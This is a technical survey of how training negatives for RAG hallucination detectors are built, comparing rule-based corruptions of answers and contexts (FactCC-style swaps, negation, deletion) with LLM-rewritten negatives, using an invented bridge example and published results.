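# Programmatic hard negatives for training hallucination detectors, compared with LLM-rewritten negatives

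## What a hallucination detector is trained on

In systems that answer questions from documents, a hallucination is a statement in the answer that the documents do not support. Large language models (LLMs) produce such statements even under retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search step fetches relevant passages and the model writes its answer from them. A hallucination detector is a second model that takes the passages (the context), the answer and usually the question, and predicts whether the context supports the answer.

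Most detectors learn from labelled examples of answers that the context supports and answers that it does not, which are called negatives. Question-answering datasets contain thousands of supported answers, but negatives are harder to get. Developers can find and label real errors, or they can create errors by corrupting a correct answer or its context with a fixed rule, or by asking an LLM to rewrite the answer incorrectly. Creating errors takes much less work than finding them, but it is unclear whether a detector trained on created errors will detect real ones.

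### Input and output

In an invented example of the task, the context is "The Harlow Bridge opened in 1932. It is 412 metres long and was designed by Ada Renn. The Corran Bridge, designed by Paul Voss, is 380 metres long." The question asks who designed the Harlow Bridge and how long it is. The gold answer, meaning a correct answer that the context supports, is "Ada Renn designed it, and it is 412 metres long."

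In *LettuceDetect*, Kovács and Recski (2025) describe a typical small detector. They join the context, question and answer into one sequence of up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) and feed it to ModernBERT, a text-encoding network they trained in two sizes, with 150 and 396 million parameters. Each answer token is labelled 0 for supported or 1 for hallucinated, and only the answer tokens count toward the training loss. The trained detector outputs the probability that each answer token is hallucinated, and neighbouring tokens above 0.5 are merged into a span. If the context supports the length but not the designer in the answer "Paul Voss designed it, and it is 412 metres long", a perfect detector would mark only "Paul Voss".

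Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, trained Llama-2-13B to write out the unsupported spans as text. Many developers skip training and prompt a general LLM to act as judge.

A training set with span labels, which mark the exact unsupported characters, can serve both detectors that locate errors and detectors that give only one verdict for the whole answer. Span labels convert easily into whole-answer verdicts. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026), for example, counts an answer as hallucinated if it contains at least one marked span. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a meta-study of detection benchmarks, points out that recovering the location of an error from a whole-answer verdict requires a further localization step.

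### Unsupported is not the same as false

This kind of detector checks the answer only against the context. If the context misprinted the length of the Harlow Bridge as 421 metres, the answer "421 metres" would be supported but false. If the answer added that the bridge carries road traffic, that claim might well be true but would still be unsupported.

An unsupported statement is either contradicted, meaning that it conflicts with the context, as "Paul Voss designed it" does, or baseless, meaning that the context has nothing on the point, as with the statement about road traffic. Datasets use different names for these two types. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), annotators chose between "Contradicted" and "Not Mentioned", and either label made an answer unfaithful.

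An answer that adds a true fact missing from the context can be a negative in one dataset and a supported example in another. Niu and colleagues put an extra tag on spans that the context does not mention but that may be correct. The tag covers 13.5% of all the spans they marked, and about 29% of those in question answering. They counted these spans as hallucinations because developers of RAG systems usually instruct the model to add no facts of its own, and because the facts a model remembers may be out of date. FaithBench, a set of human-labelled summaries, has a separate "Benign" label for content that is absent from the article but backed by world knowledge. The FaithBench paper grouped benign summaries with consistent ones when scoring detectors, whereas *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) dropped them.

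The mix of contradicted and baseless errors also depends on the system. In RAGTruth, baseless statements outnumber contradicted ones, especially in question answering. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight legal systems and counted both unsupported and contradicted answers. For one system built on GPT-5, 36.2% of answers about the EU's data-protection regulation contained an unsupported claim, but only 5.3% contained a contradicted one. This gap is at best a rough guide, because another GPT-5 system, on French questions about a national civil code, has a higher rate of contradicted answers (16.6%) than of unsupported answers overall (8.3%), which would be impossible if both counts used the same verdicts.

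### Why real errors are scarce

A hallucination detector can be trained on natural hallucinations, the unsupported statements that models produce in ordinary use, but their frequency varies widely between models. On the same set of everyday questions, Shen reports unsupported statements in 4.4% of GPT-4's answers, 8.1% of GPT-3.5's and 51.2% of Llama-2-7B's. At these rates, a team that wants 1,000 negatives has to label about 23,000 answers from GPT-4 but fewer than 2,000 from Llama-2-7B. Collecting natural hallucinations therefore takes less labeling with a weak model, although the detector may have to check a strong one when deployed.

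Those models date from 2023, but rates still vary widely. Das and colleagues found rates from 8.3% to 48.3% of answers across their systems and two bodies of law. In *K-FinHallu* (2026), a benchmark for Korean finance, human assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 answers from a live service as faulty in some way. Experts inspected 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. If the uninspected flagged answers were similar and the assessors missed no hallucinations, about 21.9% of all answers were hallucinations.

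Labelling is slow because the annotator has to read the whole context and compare it with the answer clause by clause. Niu and colleagues hired people with degrees in English, communications or related fields at $25 an hour. Two annotators labelled each answer independently, with a third review if they differed considerably. The two agreed on 91.8% of whole answers but only 78.8% of spans. Chen and colleagues, working with longer contexts, collected up to six labels per item. Even careful labels contain mistakes. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) relabelled RAGTruth and marked errors in 676 answers that the original annotators had passed as clean.

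### RAGTruth

RAGTruth has become the usual test of detectors on real errors. According to *CORTEX* (2026), it is the only public RAG benchmark whose human span labels are fine enough to test token-level predictions. Niu and colleagues built it from 2,965 prompts: 989 everyday questions, each with three retrieved passages; 1,033 requests to describe a restaurant or bar from structured data and customer reviews; and 943 news articles to summarize. Six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama-2) answered every prompt, producing 17,790 answers. Annotators marked 14,289 unsupported spans in 7,664 of the answers (43.1%) and sorted the spans into four types.

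| Type | What the annotator marks | Example from the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | A plain clash with the context, such as a wrong number or name | The data list reservations as "false"; the answer has the restaurant taking them |
| Subtle conflict | A changed term that shifts the meaning | A law bars "disparaging" trademarks; the answer has "disqualified" |
| Evident baseless information | An added detail with no backing | The data list takeout; the answer adds delivery |
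| Subtle baseless information | An inferred detail or sentiment that goes beyond the context | A recipe calls for onions; the answer has "cooked onions" |

The two conflict types cover contradicted statements, and the other two cover baseless ones. Niu and colleagues held back 150 prompts from each task for testing, with 2,700 answers in total, and left the rest for training.

The corpus has weaknesses as a benchmark. Errors appear in 68.6% of the business descriptions but in only about 30% of the answers to questions and of the summaries. As *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns, task features may therefore correlate with the label, and a detector could score better merely by recognizing a business description. Some labels also depend on an annotation convention. Annotators marked a hallucination when a model took an empty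 field in the business data to mean "no" rather than "unknown". Such cases account for 59% of the spans marked in GPT-4's business descriptions.

### Scoring a detector

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged answers that are unsupported) and recall (the share of unsupported answers that the detector flags). Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on supported examples and accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing gives 50%. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector ranks a random unsupported example as more suspect than a random supported one, so guessing gives 0.5.

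Plain accuracy is misleading when errors are rare. On GPT-4's answers to the RAGTruth questions, a detector that never flags anything is right 95.6% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%. F1 has a different weakness: it changes with the share of unsupported answers in the data. Flagging every answer gives an F1 of 0.67 when half the answers are unsupported, 0.45 at the rate of RAGTruth's questions and 0.81 at the rate of its business descriptions. On the business descriptions, Niu and colleagues report an F1 of 0.783 for a prompted GPT-4-turbo, with 100% recall and 64.3% precision, which is about what flagging every answer would get.

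Over the whole RAGTruth test set, the same GPT-4-turbo prompt reached an answer-level F1 of 63.4%, compared with 78.7% for the trained Llama-2-13B and 79.2% for the larger LettuceDetect model. Small trained detectors are still useful even with newer models available to prompt. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (Vukovic, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1, averaged over the three tasks, of 72.8% for LettuceDetect and 61.6% for a direct prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash, an efficiency-oriented model from 2025.

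Span-level scores are lower. LettuceDetect reaches an F1 of 58.9%, measured by character overlap. But people disagree about where an error begins and ends. On Mu-SHROOM, another dataset with span labels, Belikova and Rykov compared each annotator with the majority of the others and found a character-level F1 of 65.3%, which fell to 28.8% when the boundaries had to match exactly. A span score well short of 100% may partly reflect that disagreement.

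### Where negatives come from

Belikova and Rykov sort benchmarks by provenance, or how errors enter the data, and the same scheme fits training sets. Natural data consist of model outputs from the intended task, which people label afterwards; RAGTruth is the standard example. Semi-natural data also contain genuine model errors, but under conditions set up to cause them. In PsiloQA, for example, models answer without the context they need. Such conditions produce many errors quickly but over-represent the kinds of failure they provoke. In synthetic data, the builder creates the errors directly and so controls their number and type, but the method of construction may leave traces in the text.

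Synthetic negatives differ in how the wrong text is produced. A fixed rule produces a programmatic negative, for example by swapping a name or deleting a sentence, with no language model writing the text. An LLM produces an LLM-rewritten negative when prompted to turn a gold answer into an unsupported one. A few datasets fall in between, such as HADES, in which selected words were masked and a language model filled the gaps.

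In the Harlow Bridge example, a rule that replaces one person's name with another from the same context gives "Paul Voss designed it, and it is 412 metres long." An LLM prompted to write something plausible but unsupported might return "Designed by Ada Renn after she won a public competition, the Harlow Bridge stretches 412 metres." (This rewrite is also invented.) The context contradicts the answer with the swapped name, while the LLM's rewrite is baseless because the context doesn't mention a competition.

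The swapped answer and the gold answer form a minimal pair, meaning they differ in only one small part. The swapped answer is also a hard negative, meaning it is so close to a supported example that surface features do not separate the two. Both names occur in the context and the sentence keeps its structure, so a detector has to connect the right designer with the right bridge. The LLM's version changes the word order and the verb as well as the facts. Whether it is a hard negative depends on the rest of the training set. If the supported answers are all short and plain, a detector can identify the LLM's version by its length and style.

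Real errors can be hard in this sense. Shen measured how closely the sentences of an answer resemble the retrieved passages. Unsupported answers from the Llama-2 models resembled the passages less than supported answers did, but unsupported answers from GPT-4 resembled them more. The GPT-4 result is fragile because it rests on only 146 test answers, and perhaps half a dozen of those were unsupported.

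Chen and colleagues offer stronger evidence that artificial errors can be too easy to detect. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model once on HaluEval, whose wrong answers come from prompting GPT-3.5, and once on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, then tested each version on held-out data from its own source. F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval and 0.671 on RAGTruth. Part of that gap arises because F1 depends on the share of unsupported answers, which is half in HaluEval and 29.1% in RAGTruth. Accuracy was also higher on HaluEval, at 99.6% compared with 87.4% on RAGTruth.

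## Corrupting the answer by rule

A short program can turn a gold answer into a negative by changing one name, number or verb, and it can label the changed span at the same time.

### The procedure

Take the gold answer "Ada Renn designed it, and it is 412 metres long."

1. Find the parts that can change. A named-entity tagger marks names, dates and numbers and gives each a type, such as person or place. A grammatical tagger finds pronouns and auxiliary verbs ("is", "was", "has"). Here they find one person, one number, two pronouns and the verb "is".
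2. Choose a rule that has something to work on, for instance the entity swap.
3. Draw a replacement. The tagger also runs over the context, where it finds two people, Ada Renn and Paul Voss. Only Paul Voss differs from the name in the answer.
4. Apply the rule, which gives "Paul Voss designed it, and it is 412 metres long."
5. Record the changed span, here the first nine characters, and label the answer unsupported.

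Plain search-and-replace is risky in step 4 because a search for "it" also matches the letters inside "with". Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, trained a detector for Sinhala-to-English machine translation largely on rule-made errors, and their program avoids this problem by editing words by position. Step 5 is harder when a rule deletes a word, because an answer that has lost its "not" contains no wrong word to mark. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke get their labels by aligning the corrupted sentence with the original, and omissions receive no label. A builder could instead mark the verb that lost its "not".

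### The FactCC algorithm

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, built FactCC, a detector for news summaries whose rules much later work has borrowed. They did not need any gold summaries. Their program picks a random sentence from a news article, and the article supports that sentence because it contains it. In outline:

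```
supported = empty list
negatives = empty list

for each document:
    sentence = a random sentence from the document
    add (document, sentence) to supported
    for each meaning-preserving transformation P:
        add (document, P(sentence)) to supported

for each (document, sentence) in supported:
    for each meaning-changing transformation C:
        add (document, C(document, sentence)) to negatives

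for each sentence in supported and negatives:
    for each token, with a preset probability:
        delete the token or write it twice
```

The meaning-preserving transformation is back-translation. A translation system turns the sentence into French, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and then back into English, which ideally changes the wording but not the meaning. The meaning-changing transformations are entity swap, number swap, pronoun swap and negation. They take the document as input because replacement names and numbers come from it.

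With four such rules, the second loop can make up to four negatives from each supported example. But Kryściński and colleagues report that only 50.2% of their examples are negatives, so their program probably also had a balancing step.

The supported class also needs reworded sentences, which back-translation supplies. Without these paraphrases, every supported sentence would be an exact copy of a sentence in the article, and almost no negative would be. A detector could then do very well in training by searching for a verbatim match, but it would flag every correct summary that reworded its source. The second loop runs over the paraphrases too, so reworded sentences also appear among the negatives, and rewording alone predicts little.

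Kryściński and colleagues added noise because the neural summarizers of the time sometimes repeated or dropped words, and they wanted a detector that tolerated this. Rules also produce clumsy text, and a detector could learn to flag clumsiness if only the negatives were clumsy. Noise helps prevent this by making some correct examples clumsy too. The same risk exists in question answering when a program alters the negatives but leaves the human-written gold answers unchanged.

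Paraphrasing can also introduce label errors, since a bad back-translation puts an unsupported sentence into the supported class. *CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021), which used corrupted summaries to train summarizers rather than detectors, kept a back-translation only if it introduced no new named entity.

### The rules one by one

The table applies six rules to statements that the bridge context supports. The last column gives examples of broken text that a careless version of each rule can produce.

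| Rule | Supported statement | Negative | Broken text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | Ada Renn designed it | Paul Voss designed it | Corran Bridge designed it |
| Number swap | It is 412 metres long | It is 380 metres long | It opened in 380 |
| Date shift | It opened in 1932 | It opened in 1935 | It opened in 2318 |
| Pronoun swap | Ada Renn designed it | Ada Renn designed them | Them is 412 metres long |
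| Negation | It is 412 metres long | It is not 412 metres long | Ada Renn not designed it |
| Role exchange | The Harlow Bridge is longer than the Corran Bridge | The Corran Bridge is longer than the Harlow Bridge | It designed Ada Renn |

**Entity swap** imitates misattribution, in which a model attaches a real fact to the wrong person, place or organization. In an example from Kryściński and colleagues, a summarizer gave the name Nyia Parler to a quadriplegic man left in the woods, but in the article Parler is his mother. Cao and Wang annotated 600 summaries from two stronger models and found named entities in over 55% of the errors that garbled material from the source. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) still lists misattribution as a main pattern in its benchmark, although part of that benchmark is perturbed text.

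FactCC puts people, places and institutions in one pool, so it can produce sentences such as "Charlton coach Bordeaux had said". Replacing a name only with another of the same type prevents that, but a swap can still change the first mention of a name and miss the second, leave "a" before a vowel, or put a man's name next to "her". *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026), which used name swaps for a different purpose, includes instructions to replace all mentions alike, adjust "a" and "an", match gender where a pronoun refers to the person, and never use a spelling variant of the original name. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a dataset made by substituting entities, leaves updating the pronouns and abbreviations of a replaced name to future work.

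**Number swaps and date shifts** imitate a miscopied quantity or date. One summarizer in the FactCC paper dated the video game "Space Invaders" to 1970, although the source article dated it to the late 1970s. The paper describes a single pool of replacements for dates and all other numbers, so a length could replace a year. The code released by Kryściński and colleagues has separate functions for dates and numbers, both of which draw replacements from the source article. The bridge context contains only one date, so there is no other date to swap in, and the rule has to shift the year slightly instead.

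**Pronoun swap.** This rule imitates the error of losing track of who or what a sentence is about. FactCC swaps gender-specific pronouns within a grammatical group, such as one possessive for another. This keeps the syntax intact but can sound strange, as when "his estranged wife" becomes "your estranged wife" in a news report. *GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020), which corrupted summaries to test automatic measures of factual accuracy, swapped whole sets of pronouns, such as she/her for he/him, so that each sentence stayed consistent with itself. The bridge answer has no gendered pronoun. A looser rule could change "it" to "them", which would wrongly credit Ada Renn with both bridges, but the same change at the second "it" would produce the ungrammatical "them is 412 metres long".

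**Negation.** The FactCC rule finds an auxiliary verb and adds or removes "not" to imitate a reversed claim. "Ada Renn designed it" has no auxiliary, so a program has to rewrite the verb as "did not design". Gabriel and colleagues do this by guessing the tense from the verb's ending and the words before it. In *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022) negated each auxiliary separately, so a sentence with two auxiliaries gives two negative examples.

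Negation is easy to apply but is probably the least realistic of the six rules. Kryściński and colleagues saw negation errors less often than wrong names, numbers and pronouns, and a model asked for a bridge's length is unlikely to answer by saying what the length is not. The rule also works only if the original answer is correct. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which "did not" corrects a false claim.

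**Role exchange.** This rule imitates a model's reversal of a relation. A grammatical parser finds the subject and object of a verb, and the program swaps them. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke skip pronouns because a swapped pronoun often ends up in the wrong case ("him met she"), which gives the error away. The object of "Ada Renn designed it" is a pronoun, so their rule would leave the gold answer unchanged. Even if the bridge's full name replaced "it", the swapped sentence would say that a bridge designed a person. The swapped terms need to be the same kind of thing, as in the comparison in the table.

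A role exchange is hard to detect because every word stays the same. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) studied this problem for paraphrase detection in *PAWS*, using pairs such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". They trained BERT, a text-encoding network, on question pairs from Quora. It scored over 90% on such pairs but only 33% on pairs with reordered words. About 31% of the reordered pairs were true paraphrases, so BERT did little better than a model that calls every pair a paraphrase. Adding about 12,000 reordered pairs to the training data raised BERT's score on reordered pairs to 85%, but a model that ignores word order could not learn from the same pairs.

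Obeysekara and Jayatilleke found that role exchanges were the hardest of their error types to detect. Their detector's token-level F1 was 0.804 on exchanges, compared with 0.916 on entity swaps and 0.933 on number changes. The exact gap is uncertain because only about 40 test sentences began with an exchange and many negatives contained a second change. Exchanges were rare in training, but number changes were almost as rare, so rarity does not explain the whole gap.

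Two of these projects also swapped words for their antonyms, which would turn "longer" into "shorter" in the bridge example. The basic rules are still in use. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) adapts the swaps from FactCC and CLIFF but uses a language model to make them.

### Coverage and broken text

A rule can only change what an answer contains. Gabriel and colleagues tried to put one entity error into each summary and succeeded with 59% of the one-sentence summaries in XSum, a dataset of BBC articles, and 75% of the longer CNN/Daily Mail summaries. When they allowed up to three errors, they changed 86% of the XSum summaries and 94% of the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, but the average XSum summary had only 1.6 errors.

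Without quotas, a program produces a mix of error types that depends on which rules apply to the answers. Of Obeysekara and Jayatilleke's 32,577 corrupted translations, 12,718 began with an antonym, 937 with a number change and 895 with a role exchange. A builder who wants more of the rare types has to set quotas and search for suitable answers. Answers with no names, numbers or dates will yield few negatives other than negations.

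A detector can use broken text to identify the negatives without reading the context. Zhang and colleagues scored each reordered sentence with a language model trained on a billion words and kept it only if it was nearly as probable as the original. Only about 3% of candidates passed this and the other constraints. Annotators still had to fix 22% of the surviving Quora questions, often because of slips such as "a apple", and rejected another 12%.

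Obeysekara and Jayatilleke screened their corrupted sentences with an automatic grammar checker. It rejected only 109 of 32,686, but it allowed up to two errors per sentence, so the low rejection rate is weak evidence that the sentences were grammatical. A detector they trained without the Sinhala source still reached an AUROC of 0.850, compared with 0.970 for the full detector, which suggests that the negatives contained clues unrelated to the source. Not all of these clues came from rules. About a third of the negatives in that experiment started as text sampled at random from a translation model, and the paper names both this text and the antonyms as likely giveaways.

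### What makes a negative hard

The same rule can produce easy or hard negatives, and the source of the replacement probably matters most. Gabriel and colleagues keep two dictionaries of names sorted by type, one for entities in the source document and one for entities in the whole corpus. A name from the first gives an in-source error ("Paul Voss designed it"), while a name from the second usually gives an out-of-source error ("Lena Ortiz designed it", where the context doesn't mention Lena Ortiz).

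A word-overlap check, which counts how many of the answer's words occur in the context, shows the difference. All ten words of the gold answer occur there. With "Paul Voss" the count is still ten, so the check cannot separate the negative from the gold answer. With "Lena Ortiz" it falls to eight. A detector could catch the out-of-source error by looking for names that aren't in the context, but to catch the in-source error it has to work out which designer belongs to which bridge. Changing 412 to 380 likewise requires it to match each length to its bridge, because 380 metres is the length of the other bridge.

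Gabriel and colleagues' results with ROUGE-1, a standard measure of word overlap, illustrate how little such a check can detect. When they inserted up to three errors such as negations into XSum summaries, the average score rose slightly, from 10.61 to 10.92. Entity errors lowered it only slightly, to 10.33.

In-source swaps need a second candidate in the context. If a passage mentions only one person, the builder has to use an outside name or a different rule. Outside names also imitate real errors to some extent, because models do add material that the source lacks. Cao and Wang found that 58.7% of the XSum summaries from one of their two models contained at least one such error that they could not verify from Wikipedia either. They note that their in-source swaps cover none of these errors.

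Using outside names solves only part of that problem, because "Lena Ortiz designed it" still contradicts the context, which names Ada Renn. None of the six rules adds a new detail, such as a design competition. Answer-side rules therefore produce mostly contradicted statements, whereas baseless statements are more common in RAGTruth.

**Entity type.** Replacing an entity with one of the wrong type often leaves a sentence that looks wrong by itself, such as one saying that a bridge designed something. This is a good reason to swap only entities of the same type, but the experimental evidence for doing so is thin. Cao and Wang trained summarizers with their same-type swaps and with FactCC's negatives, then scored the summaries with QuestEval, an automatic measure of factual consistency. With their own training method, same-type swaps scored higher in all four combinations of model and dataset,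 by 0.03 to 0.16 points. With an alternative method, they scored lower in three of the four, once by 0.83 points. FactCC's negatives also include negations and pronoun swaps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of entity type, and it tests summarizers rather than detectors.

**Size of the number.** "It is 9 metres long" looks doubtful for a major bridge even without the context, but "It is 421 metres long" does not. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* similarly classes large numerical errors as obvious and fine-grained ones as subtle. Devaraj and colleagues replaced each number with a random one of the same order of magnitude, such as 3 with 7 or 99 with 74. Under that rule, 412 could become anything from 100 to 999.

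Obeysekara and Jayatilleke usually stay closer to the original number. They add or subtract a random amount of up to 20% of the value, or up to 10 if that is larger, which puts the new length between 330 and 494 metres. Sometimes they append a digit instead, which makes the number about ten times as large. The 20% rule is unsuitable for years because it can change 1932 to anything from 1546 to 2318. As described, it could also turn 3 into a negative number.

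Making a single change to a correct answer produces a minimal pair, while further changes give a detector more chances to detect the corruption. Gabriel and colleagues tested a metric that generates questions about a summary and tries to answer them from the article. Its average score on XSum was 27.9 for clean summaries, 23.2 for summaries with up to one entity error and 15.8 for those with up to three. Hard negatives should therefore probably contain one change each, although real answers can contain several errors, so a training set may also need some examples with more than one. About 43% of Obeysekara and Jayatilleke's corrupted translations combine two changes.

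Combining changes can also make the answer correct again. Swapping the name and then negating the verb gives "Paul Voss did not design it", which the context supports. The original FactCC pseudocode adds negatives to the same set that its second loop reads, so a literal implementation could produce such sentences. Keeping negatives in a separate list, as in the outline above, prevents this.

### FactCC's first result

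Kryściński and colleagues generated 1,003,355 training examples from CNN and Daily Mail articles and used them to train a 110-million-parameter version of BERT. They tested it on sentences from real summaries produced by the models in ten published papers. They labelled 503 test sentences themselves because crowd workers' labels were too inconsistent.

For comparison, they trained the same BERT model on two existing datasets with human labels. MNLI contains pairs of sentences labeled by whether the first implies the second, and FEVER contains claims to check against evidence. They removed the neutral class from both. FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74.15%, while the models trained on MNLI and FEVER reached 51.51% and 52.07%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

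In a second test, each article sentence came with one correct and one incorrect claim, and the detector had to give the correct claim the higher score. FactCC ranked 30.0% of the pairs incorrectly, compared with 35.9% for an earlier BERT model trained on natural language inference data.

The recorded spans were also useful for training a version of FactCC to also mark the wrong words and the article passage to compare them with. This version had a balanced accuracy of 72.88%. Crowd workers who saw its highlights checked sentences 21% faster and agreed with each other more often, though agreement remained low.

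The first result shows that a detector trained only on rule-made negatives can find some real errors. It is less clear how much the rules contributed, because FactCC trained on whole articles from the same news sources as the test summaries, whereas MNLI and FEVER contain short texts from elsewhere. Kryściński and colleagues name this mismatch as a likely reason for the gap.

The method also suited the summarizers of the time, which mostly copied and compressed single sentences or short stretches of the article, so a corrupted article sentence looked much like a faulty summary sentence. Most of FactCC's mistakes involved common-sense errors, which are easy for people to spot but hard to capture in a rule. FactCC also read one summary sentence at a time, so it could not handle errors that depend on several summary sentences.

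Kryściński and colleagues published a revised paper in November 2020 with slightly different figures, possibly because they corrected some misaligned test examples. The revision added a test on XSum, where summaries reword the article much more.

| Training data for BERT | CNN/Daily Mail, 2019 preprint | CNN/Daily Mail, 2020 paper | XSum, 2020 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC's rules | 74.15% | 72.65% | 54.11% |
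| MNLI | 51.51% | 51.39% | 59.92% |
| FEVER | 52.07% | 52.07% | 55.23% |

All figures are balanced accuracy. On XSum, FactCC's advantage disappeared and it scored below both of the other models.

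## Corrupting the context by rule

A rule can also leave the gold answer unchanged and edit the context so that it no longer supports the answer. Deleting the supporting text makes the answer baseless, an error that rules for editing answers rarely produce. The same answer can then appear in the training data twice, once with each label, so a detector cannot predict the label from the answer's wording alone.

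### The operations

The table shows the results of five operations on the bridge context, always with the gold answer "Ada Renn designed it, and it is 412 metres long." The last column shows the result of the word-overlap check, which was ten for the original context.

| Operation | Context after the change | Unsupported part of the answer | Type | Answer words in the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
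| Delete the supporting sentence | The Harlow Bridge opened in 1932. The Corran Bridge, designed by Paul Voss, is 380 metres long. | All of it | Baseless | 4 |
| Delete a phrase | The Harlow Bridge opened in 1932. It is 412 metres long. The Corran Bridge, designed by Paul Voss, is 380 metres long. | The designer | Baseless | 7 |
| Replace the passage | The Tarrant Bridge opened in 1951. It is 367 metres long and was designed by Tomas Beck. | All of it | Baseless | 7 |
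| Replace a name | The Harlow Bridge opened in 1932. It is 412 metres long and was designed by Lena Ortiz. The Corran Bridge, designed by Paul Voss, is 380 metres long. | The designer | Contradicted | 8 |
| Exchange two names | The Harlow Bridge opened in 1932. It is 412 metres long and was designed by Paul Voss. The Corran Bridge, designed by Ada Renn, is 380 metres long. | The designer | Contradicted | 10 |

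Deletion usually leaves the context with no information about the answer's claim, while a new name or number makes the context contradict it. Replacing the whole passage can do either. The Tarrant passage does not mention the Harlow Bridge, so the answer is baseless, but another article about the Harlow Bridge might give a different length and contradict the answer. The detector also needs the question here, because otherwise "it" in the answer could mean the Tarrant Bridge, and the answer would look contradicted.

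Replacing a name in the context lowers its word overlap with the answer, even if the new name comes from the same passage, because the name used in the answer no longer appears in the context. Swapping the two designers' names avoids this because all ten words remain in the context.

If a dataset marks where in the passage each answer occurs, a program can find the supporting sentence directly. Free-form answers need an extra step to find it. Span labels are harder to produce when a rule removes text from the context instead of changing the answer, because the program has to work out which part of the answer depended on the missing text.

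Deleting "The Harlow Bridge opened in 1932" would leave "It" in the next sentence with nothing to refer to, so the answer would accidentally lose its support. Deletion also shortens the context, so a detector might learn to flag answers with short contexts. A builder can prevent this by deleting irrelevant sentences from the supported examples too.

### Deleting phrases without breaking the sentence

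*Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) studied deletion in fact checking, where a model reads a claim and some evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. The claim corresponds to the answer in hallucination detection, and the evidence to the context. The study used three datasets based on Wikipedia: FEVER, where the evidence is usually one sentence; VitaminC, built from factual edits to single sentences; and HoVer, where a claim needs two to four sentences from different articles.

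In FEVER and HoVer, the program deletes whole sentences. In all three datasets, it also deletes optional parts of sentences, which can be removed without making the sentence ungrammatical or changing the meaning of the rest. A part-of-speech tagger and a grammatical parser find prepositional phrases, subordinate clauses and modifiers (nouns, adjectives, adverbs and numbers). Templates find full dates, and the program deletes only part of each date, such as the year. The page title always comes before the evidence, so pronouns still have something to refer to.

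For example, a clause saying that North Vietnam "existed from 1945 to 1976" refutes the claim that it existed from 1945 to 1978. If that clause is deleted, the evidence no longer refutes the claim. But some deletions make no difference. Deleting "four" from "four years in federal prison" still leaves support for the claim that Efraim Diveroli received a federal prison sentence.

Atanasova and colleagues chose deletion over replacement because they wanted to know which information a model relies on. A replacement word might itself have changed the prediction.

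### What people and models made of the gaps

The team trained three text encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) on each dataset and selected test examples that all three classified correctly with the full evidence. They then deleted part of the evidence and sorted the examples by the models' new predictions, taking 1,000 for each of the three outcomes in the table below. Three crowd workers judged whether the remaining evidence was still sufficient and, if it was, gave the reason. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

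| Models' verdict after the deletion | People: insufficient | People: sufficient, deleted text irrelevant | People: sufficient, fact repeated elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three: sufficient | 430 | 524 | 46 |
| Models disagree | 823 | 150 | 27 |
| All three: insufficient | 972 | 18 | 10 |

Deleting text at random and labelling every result unsupported will therefore mislabel some examples. Keeping only the deletions that all three models flag would cut the mislabelled share to 2.8% in this sample, but it would also discard the hardest negatives, the 430 real gaps that all three missed.

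Most of those 430 disagreements involved a deleted sentence. When all three models classified the evidence as sufficient, people disagreed in 275 of 400 cases with a deleted sentence but in only 155 of 600 with a deleted phrase. The disagreement rate was highest on HoVer, at 156 of 200. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the models have difficulty combining facts from several sentences.

Among the phrases, missing adverbs were the hardest for the models to notice. They recognized only 21% of these gaps. Subordinate clauses were the next hardest. Dates were the easiest, at 63%, followed by numbers. These percentages depend on how the team selected the examples, so the ranking is more informative than the figures. The ranking is still plausible. For example, one claim was that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" a screenplay, and if the evidence loses only "heavily", every name and verb in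 the claim still has a match.

### Training on deletions

Atanasova and colleagues then used deletion to make training data. From each claim with sufficient evidence they built three kinds of new example:

- a negative, in which the evidence has lost a sentence or phrase and the two models not being trained both find it insufficient;
- a supported or refuted example with its original label, in which the full evidence has gained a distractor, the sentence from the same document that shares the most words with the claim;
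- a negative with the distractor as its only evidence.

The distractor appears under both kinds of label, so word overlap with the claim becomes a less reliable clue. The team either added these examples to the training set or used them in an extra contrastive loss, which moves the model's representation of the original example closer to the version with added text and away from the versions with missing text.

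The abstract reports a gain of up to 17.8 F1 points in judging whether evidence is sufficient, but the largest gain in the results table is 16.8 points, for BERT on HoVer (from 58.2 to 75.0). Adding the examples to the training set improved all three models on all three datasets by at least 5.6 points. BERT also relied much less on the claim alone. On HoVer, when given no evidence, the original BERT treated 36% of the test claims as if it had enough information, compared with less than 1% after the new training.

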